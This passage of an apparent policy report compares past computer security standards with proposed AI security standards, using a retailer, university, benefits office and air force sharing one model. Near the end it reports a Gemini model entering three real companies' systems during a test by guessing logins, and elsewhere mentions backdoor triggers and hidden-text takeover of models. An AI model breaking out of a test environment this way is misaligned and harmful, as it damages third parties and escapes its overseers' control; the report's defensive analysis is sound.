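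The National Research Council noted in 1991 that none of the rated computers had been evaluated with its network software, although many would be connected to networks. Adding that software formally voided a computer's rating.

The government responded with a modest goal, "C2 by '92", and required agencies that handled national security information to buy C2 systems. The number of evaluations rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994. The logins, permissions and logs that C2 required are now common in ordinary operating systems. Their spread is the best evidence that the criteria achieved something, although Lipner thinks manufacturers might have added these features anyway.

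Lipner judges that the criteria did more harm than good because they drew researchers and manufacturers into work that few customers valued. He reviewed the criteria while working for Digital Equipment, so he knew the process well but probably shared the manufacturers' frustrations. His account of demand is convincing because about four fifths of the 76 evaluations were at C2 or B1.

### Letting each group write its own requirements

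The American centre evaluated only American manufacturers' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain published draft criteria that separated what a product does from how thoroughly someone has checked it. A bank could ask for strong integrity with moderate checking, a combination that no American grade covered.

This flexibility would make it harder for manufacturers to spread the cost of development and evaluation over many customers. A buyer could choose one of five basic sets of features, add any of five extras, such as integrity or availability, and pick one of six levels of checking. That makes 960 possible combinations, compared with six passing grades in the American system, so few products would share one. The National Research Council still preferred a less rigid scheme, with guidelines to help inexperienced buyers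 choose sensible combinations.

The Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced both the American and the European criteria in the late 1990s, takes this approach further. It is a shared vocabulary for describing requirements, and it works in three steps:

1. A group of buyers writes a "protection profile", which lists what it needs from a type of product without saying how to build it.
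2. A manufacturer writes a "security target", which explains how its product meets those requirements.
3. An evaluator tests the product against the security target.

A hospital could write a profile that stresses privacy and availability for its records system, and an army could write one for a radio that must resist capture. Neither has to accept the other's priorities, but evaluators can read both profiles.

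The arrangement also spared manufacturers repeated evaluations. Before it, an American company often needed one evaluation at home and another in Europe, and had to show foreign evaluators design details it considered secret. By 2014, according to Lipner, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

Countries accept each other's routine evaluations, but they still want their own people to check their most sensitive systems. In 1991, American officials told the National Research Council that they might accept foreign evaluations up to about B1 but not above. The later agreement has a similar limit. Since 2014, its members have had to recognise only the two lowest of seven levels of checking, unless the evaluation follows a profile that they developed together.

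The Common Criteria solved the problem of different goals better than the problem of weak evidence. In its early years it relied on extensive design documents, as its predecessor had. Lipner writes that when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better than others. The comparison is not quite fair, because researchers look hardest at popular products, many of which had certificates. But the member countries reached a similar view and eventually replaced detailed examination of designs with narrow tests of specific features. In 2014 the American scheme announced that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost.

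### A narrow standard that business adopted too

FIPS 140, a US government standard, covers only cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. NIST published the first version in 1994 and has run the testing programme with Canada since 1995. Private laboratories do the tests and government staff review the results. The standard's four levels range from basic correctness to hardware that detects and resists physical attack.

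US agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive unclassified information. Businesses use them too, and the payment card industry accepts validation at the third level as one way to approve the hardware that protects customers' PINs. A bank and a tax office both want the encryption to work and the keys to stay secret, even though they may disagree about who should read a file. Both properties are fairly easy to test. For example, a laboratory can encrypt a known message with a known key and compare the output with the only correct answer.

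Even so, revisions to the standard and government reviews under it are slow. NIST issued the second version in 2001, published a draft of the third in 2007 and did not approve it until 2019. The queue for government review grew so long that in 2024 NIST began issuing interim certificates after a shorter check.

A certificate also applies to only one version of a module. If the manufacturer repairs a flaw, the repaired version may have to wait for validation while the flawed one still has its certificate. A benefits office must then choose between the safer module and the one that satisfies the rules. A standard for AI would cause the same problem if it certified individual versions and approval of security fixes took months.

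### What the successes had in common

The parts of these standards that lasted were requirements that many users already wanted. C2 required logins and logs, which a university needs as much as an army does. FIPS 140 covers one component with a clear function. Where users' needs differed, the Common Criteria let them state their requirements in a shared vocabulary, and NIST's overlays are meant to work the same way.

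Government purchasing led manufacturers to seek C2 ratings for products they already planned to sell, but not to build B3 systems for a handful of customers. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position if most of their income comes from businesses, so an agency's demand for a special version of a model will influence them less than a demand that other customers share.

The failures came from ranking every user's needs on one scale, accepting documents as proof and testing more slowly than products changed. FedRAMP and the Pentagon's contractor certification programme, CMMC, have had some of the same problems. High-security products had a small market partly because computers in the 1980s held less worth stealing, so this history does not show that strict standards always fail. A frontier model's weights may justify stricter protection than a payroll system did.

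### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The old standards depended on experts being able to say exactly what a secure product should do. They can do this for encryption, because a given message and key have one correct result, but a language model summarising a benefits claim could produce thousands of acceptable summaries and many harmful ones that look acceptable. The Pentagon's highest grades also required a security core small enough for people to analyse completely, which is not possible with a language model's billions of weights.

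Updates to AI models are also harder to check. The Pentagon's evaluation centre let manufacturers of C2 and B1 products improve them without a complete new evaluation, because engineers could usually trace what a change in the code affected. Retraining can alter every weight in a model at once. Training a model to program better may also change how it responds to a question about poisons, and only new tests will reveal this.

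Splitting duties between AI agents may also protect less than splitting them between employees. Clark and Wilson's rules work because two employees rarely share the same dishonest plan. If one AI agent orders goods and another approves the payment, but both run on the same model, a single hidden trigger or cleverly worded invoice could mislead both. A company would need a person or a substantially different system to handle one of the steps.

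The comparison still works for the ordinary software around a model. Engineers can specify who may copy the weights, which files an agent may open and where it may send data. The rule against writing data to a lower security level may suit AI agents better than it suited officers in the 1980s. The benefits office's chatbot could never contact outsiders, but under this rule an agent could do so until it read a confidential file. A caseworker would then have to check and send any reply to a claimant.

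## Designs for a standard that all four groups could use

A shared AI security standard could take four main forms: a common baseline with overlays, security levels based on what a model can do, terms that the largest buyer sets and the rest of the market copies, or a general law with exemptions. How well each would work depends on how the four groups' requirements differ. These differences are easiest to see when all four groups use the same model.

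### One model in four places

In a hypothetical example, a developer supplies the same model to four users. A retailer's website uses a hosted copy to answer shoppers' questions. A university keeps a licensed copy of the weights on its own server and searches them for hidden triggers. A benefits office uses a hosted copy to find information in case files. An air force runs a copy on an air-gapped Secret network to plan supply flights.

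| | Retailer | University | Benefits office | Air force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Enough to investigate a breach, kept for weeks | Enough to repeat each experiment | Every question, file and answer, kept until no claimant can appeal | Every action, for cleared staff to review |
| Supplier monitoring | Wanted, to catch people who misuse the chatbot | Unwanted, because the supplier would see the tests | Acceptable for finding faults, but not for training on case files | Forbidden |
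| Updates | As soon as they are ready | None until the study ends | After a trial on sample files | After full tests, when staff can carry them in |
| Outside connections | Website, stock system and payment service | Research partners | Case files only | None |
| Publication | Nothing about shoppers | Methods, results and flaws | A public description of the tool, but no case files | Nothing |

### Stricter demands and opposed demands

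All four groups want access logs and limits on outside connections, but at different strengths. They all want to know who has used the model, though they differ in how much detail is worth recording. They also want to close any connection they do not need. A standard can arrange requirements like these in levels and let each user choose a level.

The retailer wants old conversation logs deleted, while the benefits office needs them for years. The standard can meet both needs by specifying who keeps the logs. The benefits office can then store its own record for appeals and still require the supplier to delete its copy.

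Supplier monitoring, updates and publication are different, because what protects one user harms another. A supplier protects the retailer by reading prompts to catch fraudsters, but if it reads the air force's prompts, it learns where the aircraft are going. A standard with levels cannot reconcile these demands, because neither is a stricter version of the other.

A standard can still reduce some of these conflicts. Suppose that on 1 March the developer releases a new version to fix a flaw that lets hidden text in a document take over the model. The retailer switches that day because strangers send its chatbot text all the time. The benefits office needs two weeks for its trial, and the air force needs three months. The university waits until September because the new weights may not contain the trigger it is looking for.

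All four groups could follow a rule that gives them 14 days either to install a fix or to record why they are waiting and what limits the danger in the meantime. The university, for example, could record that only its own team can send text to its copy of the model. Requiring everyone to install fixes within 14 days would ruin the university's study and force the air force to use an untested model, while banning changes to a model without full tests would leave the retailer exposed. The flexible rule is weaker than a duty to update because a careless user can fill the record with excuses, so somebody has to read it.

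Supplier monitoring is harder to settle. A standard could require monitoring for misuse but let each user choose the monitor, so the air force would appoint its own inspectors. That would satisfy the air force, but not a supplier worried about misuse by the air force itself.

The hardest part of a shared standard to agree on may be the rule for publishing flaws. The university wants to tell the developer about a flaw privately and then publish it. The air force may refuse even to tell the developer, because a report would reveal how it uses the model, or because it hopes to exploit the same flaw in an enemy's copy. The retailer and the benefits office would then keep using a model with a flaw that the air force knew about.

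### A common baseline with overlays

NIST began its work on overlays for AI with a concept paper, which NIST (2025) released on 14 August of that year. The project covers five uses:

- assistants built on generative AI, such as chatbots;
- predictive AI, which forecasts something from data;
- single AI agents;
- groups of AI agents;
- the work of AI developers.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", so NIST renamed the project in October without changing any requirements. The same chatbot is now an AI system in European standards and an SI system in new American ones, so a contract that cites both should state that the terms mean the same thing.

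The only overlay with any published content is the one for predictive AI, for which NIST (2026) released an outline in January. It gives examples of how an overlay would adapt the catalogue of security controls:

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the overlay would add |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Yes | The limits on access also apply to AI agents and training software, and each should have its own identity |
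| Impact analyses (CM-4) | Yes | Staff also check how a change affects the model's behaviour, because a small change in settings can alter it significantly |
| Prevent exfiltration (SC-7(10)) | No | Staff test whether an outsider could extract training data or details of the model |

Supporters can point out that a supplier would have to prove compliance with most controls only once. Suppose the four users' overlays contain 300 controls each, and 270 of these are the same in all four. An assessor checks the 270 once and the other 30 once for each user, which makes 390 checks instead of 1,200. If only 100 controls were the same, there would be 900 checks, so the benefit of the design depends on how many controls the users share. The SL5 draft shows how far an overlay can adapt the same catalogue, since it addresses the most capable attackers.

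An overlay can also handle conflicting demands, because it can change the wording of a control for one group. An overlay for researchers could let them freeze a model for the length of a study, while one for online shops could require prompt updates. The disadvantage is that buyers would learn little from a claim that a product meets the standard unless they also knew which overlay the supplier had followed.

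NIST's plan does not yet offer a standard that suits all four groups. Its five overlays differ by type of AI rather than type of user, so the retailer, the university, the benefits office and the air force would all use the same overlay for assistants. NIST expects each organisation to adapt the overlays further. It also assumes that users have already put the moderate baseline in place, although it has asked for alternatives. This assumption suits the benefits office, but a small laboratory would have to work through 287 controls before reaching the part about AI, and the air force selects its controls under separate rules for national security systems.

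The work has also been slow. NIST first hoped to issue a draft overlay in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026. By late October, the project's page still offered only the concept paper and the outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Agencies that buy AI agents now will have to adapt the catalogue themselves. The overlays will also be voluntary, and NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they find useful.

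### Why NIST may stop ranking priorities

NIST's other project, the Cyber AI Profile, shows how hard it is to give everyone the same advice. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security goals for any organisation, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December, has three parts, on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It gives each goal a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) so that organisations with little money know where to start.

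NIST received more than 1,400 comments, and many commenters found the priorities unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) set out four ways to respond, and NIST preferred to drop the priorities altogether. It reasoned that hospitals, shops and critical infrastructure may need to do different things first, and that priorities would soon go out of date. A security manager might also fail to get money for something vital to the organisation because the Profile ranked it third.

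This is good evidence because NIST tried to write one list for everyone. A profile without priorities will fit all four users in the example, but it will be less useful to a university department with one security officer, who most needs to know what to do first. NIST says that priorities can work well in profiles for a single sector, so it could leave them out of the common list and let each group publish its own ranking.

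The comments also support a common baseline. Participants felt strongly that NIST should build on existing practice instead of inventing a separate discipline for AI. NIST gives the example of encryption, which works the same way for stored model weights as for any other stored data. Some commenters wanted agreed minimum standards for a few areas where AI differs, including what AI agents may access and how to test that a system has recovered from an attack.

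As of November 2026, the renamed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed comments on the project as under review. The finished Profile will be voluntary, but it could still matter a good deal. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary, suggests that regulators, agencies and people who sue after a breach could use it to judge whether an organisation took enough care.

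### The European and international standards

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted a baseline standard for AI security on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. They apply mainly to developers, to the "system operators" who run AI systems and to the "data custodians" who control the data. A company that builds a model and uses it itself counts as both developer and operator. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the standard builds on a British code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, so much of it should already be familiar outside the EU.

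National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. EVS, Estonia's standards body, brought it into force on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published ETSI's text a week later. Endorsement makes the standard official in a country but does not show that any company there follows it. Estonia's catalogue does not link it to any EU directive or regulation, so following it does not by itself prove that a company complies with EU law.

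The requirements can be compared with what the four users want:

| Demand | What ETSI's standard requires or recommends | Fit with the four users |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Operators must log what the system and its users do | Good, because whoever runs the system keeps the log |
| Supplier monitoring | Developers and operators should monitor the model's performance | Poor for the air force, whose developer cannot see the model |
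| Updates | Developers must provide security updates where possible, and operators must pass them on | Poor for anyone who needs a frozen version |
| Outside connections | The AI system gets only the permissions on other systems that it needs | Good |
| Publication | Developers and operators must publish a policy for reporting flaws | Good for the university, awkward for the air force |

The standard works well for access logs and outside connections, where the users differ only in strictness. It partly resolves the conflict over updates. Operators must tell users before updating a model, and developers should help operators evaluate changes, for example by letting them test new versions early. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply, so the university and the air force can confirm that a frozen copy is genuine.

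ETSI avoids the university's objections by not designing its standard for academics who create and test AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. This exclusion is sensible for a student's experiment on public data, but less so for a laboratory that holds a developer's closed weights, because a thief gains just as much from a copy that nobody intended to deploy.

ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard that ISO and IEC issued on 14 October 2026, has a wider scope. ISO/IEC (2026) says it applies to companies, government entities and non-profit organisations of any size that develop or use AI, which includes all four groups. According to ISO's summary, reproduced on ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* page, the standard helps organisations understand, detect and reduce threats such as data poisoning and model theft.

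ISO could include everyone partly because the document gives guidance, and organisations can ignore whatever does not suit them. A mandatory rule on updates would have started the dispute between the retailer and the university. Because the guidance is optional, a buyer learns little from a supplier's statement that it uses ISO/IEC 27090 and should ask which measures the supplier has taken. The standard is too new for good evidence of how many organisations use it. It took a long time to write. DIN's *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (2025), a German project listing, gives the start date as 15 September 2022, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

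The four groups may find it easier to agree on vocabulary than on rules. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents, which it hopes will give other standards a common language. If a university and an air force use the same name for an attack, they can compare defences even if they handle updates in opposite ways.

### Levels set by what the model can do

The second design bases security requirements on the model's abilities, regardless of who uses it. Google DeepMind's framework already does this inside one company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar approach for governments. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their training runs and weights, and the requirements would become stricter and more detailed as models became more capable.

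Supporters make a strong case that every copy of a model's weights needs the same protection, because a stolen model can do the same harm whether the thief took it from a university or an air force. The design also avoids burdening most users. Belfield expects only a few companies to be able to afford the largest training runs, and thinks complying would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development.

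Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, so a thief could take the weights before anyone had measured how dangerous they were. Because developers can estimate computing power before training starts, governments have used it as a stand-in for ability. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as a common threshold in 2024.

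That stand-in becomes less accurate as training methods improve. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using only an eighth as many, far below the threshold. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. A government can lower the threshold regularly, but the rule would then cover more harmless models too. A better rule would use computing power to decide how to protect a model during training, and tests of its abilities to decide what happens afterwards.

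In the example, all four users have the same model, so this design would put them all on the same level. A shared level is appropriate for protecting the weights but for almost nothing else. The benefits office's files are just as private if it uses a weak model, and an air force that translates intercepted messages with a ten-year-old program still needs to keep the messages secret. The level for logs and connections should therefore depend on the user's data as well as the model.

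Capability levels cannot resolve conflicting demands. A very capable model gives the developer more reason to monitor its use but also gives the air force more reason to keep the developer out, because the air force will trust such a model with more important plans.

### Terms set by the largest buyer

A powerful customer can sometimes create a standard without persuading anyone else to adopt it. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence law directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI suppliers. Crowell & Moring expect these requirements to significantly affect the general market because the Pentagon buys so much. They think the requirements may also help establish standards that companies follow outside national security.

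This could be quicker than an international agreement, because a developer has to satisfy only one customer and can then offer the result to everyone. It also solves a funding problem, because the retailer would never pay for defences against foreign spies but would benefit if the developer built them for the Pentagon.

Whether a requirement spreads depends on how cheaply the developer can meet it for one customer alone. Suppose a developer earns $80 million a year in profit from the Pentagon, which is considering three demands:

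| The Pentagon's demand | Yearly cost for the Pentagon alone | Yearly cost for all customers | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better protection for the weights | No use, because a spy would take another copy | $50 million | Protects every copy, so the retailer benefits |
| Support staff with security clearances | $20 million | $900 million | Runs a separate service, so nothing changes for the retailer |
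| A data centre that could resist the most capable states | No use, for the same reason | $1 billion | Gives up the contract, unless the Pentagon pays |

The Pentagon's terms would therefore spread some of the stricter demands, but not the most expensive ones, which would fail as the Pentagon's highest security grades did in the 1980s. The Pentagon could change this by paying more or by making those demands jointly with other large buyers.

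When customers' demands conflict, suppliers are more likely to make separate products. Anthropic, for example, still monitors the public version of Claude but cannot monitor Claude Gov. This is good for other customers, because if the Pentagon's terms had spread to the whole market, the retailer would have lost the supplier's help against fraudsters.

This design's weakness is that the Pentagon, as the largest buyer, would write rules for its own needs. Universities and foreign hospitals would have to accept those rules without being consulted, and the Pentagon has no particular reason to protect a researcher's right to publish. It must also weigh security against the speed of AI development, and the balance it chooses may not suit a benefits office. An open comment period would help, as long as the Pentagon published its reasons for rejecting objections.

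### A general law with exemptions

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt at a law that covers nearly everyone. It imposes two main security duties. "High-risk" systems, which include those public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, must resist attempts to alter their behaviour or performance, such as data poisoning. Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so it uses part of the capability design.

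A law has an advantage over the other designs because suppliers cannot decline it. The retailer has too little bargaining power to inspect the developer's defences, but the European Commission can investigate the developer and fine it. The developer's duty also covers the model whichever civilian customer buys it.

In the EU AI Act, lawmakers dealt with the users whose needs differed most by exempting much of what they do. *Article 2*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, excludes systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to *Recital 24* in the same copy, lawmakers considered public international law a more appropriate framework for military activity. The Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

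In the example, the air force's planning system would be exempt, and the benefits office's chatbot would probably be high-risk if it influenced decisions. Software that the university built only for its study would be exempt, but the model itself would not be, because the developer also sells it to shops. The retailer's chatbot would probably not be high-risk, so the retailer would depend mainly on the maker's duty.

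Exempting the air force removes its conflict with the other users but leaves it without a shared standard. The remaining users still disagree, for example about whether to install updates at once, as the retailer wants, or try them first, as the benefits office wants. For these users, the Act works best as a legal minimum, with technical standards filling in the details.

The limits of the exemptions are also unclear. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is not exempt. If a police agency uses one system to look for a foreign spy and then a burglar, the first search may be exempt while the second is not, even though the staff, server and passwords are the same. The agency would be wise to apply the civilian rules to both searches, since a separate system would cost more and an attacker could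 use any weakness that the exempt search left in a shared one.

The exemption for research is already in dispute. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing login details. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers reach in such cases. By mid-October the EU's AI Office was looking into similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the rules' enforcement.

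The legal question is when research ends. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer can argue that its test was meant to stay in a simulated environment and escaped by accident. The Commission can reply that three companies' real computers are real-world conditions, whatever the developer intended. The Commission has the better argument about the harm, but the developer may have the better one about the wording, because "testing" usually means something done deliberately.

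A clearer rule would depend on what the model can reach. Experiments on an isolated machine could stay exempt, so a university could search its copy for triggers without asking permission. The security duties would apply once a developer gives a capable agent a route to the internet, even for a test. Developers would then have a good reason to disconnect test machines before testing, which would also have protected the three companies.
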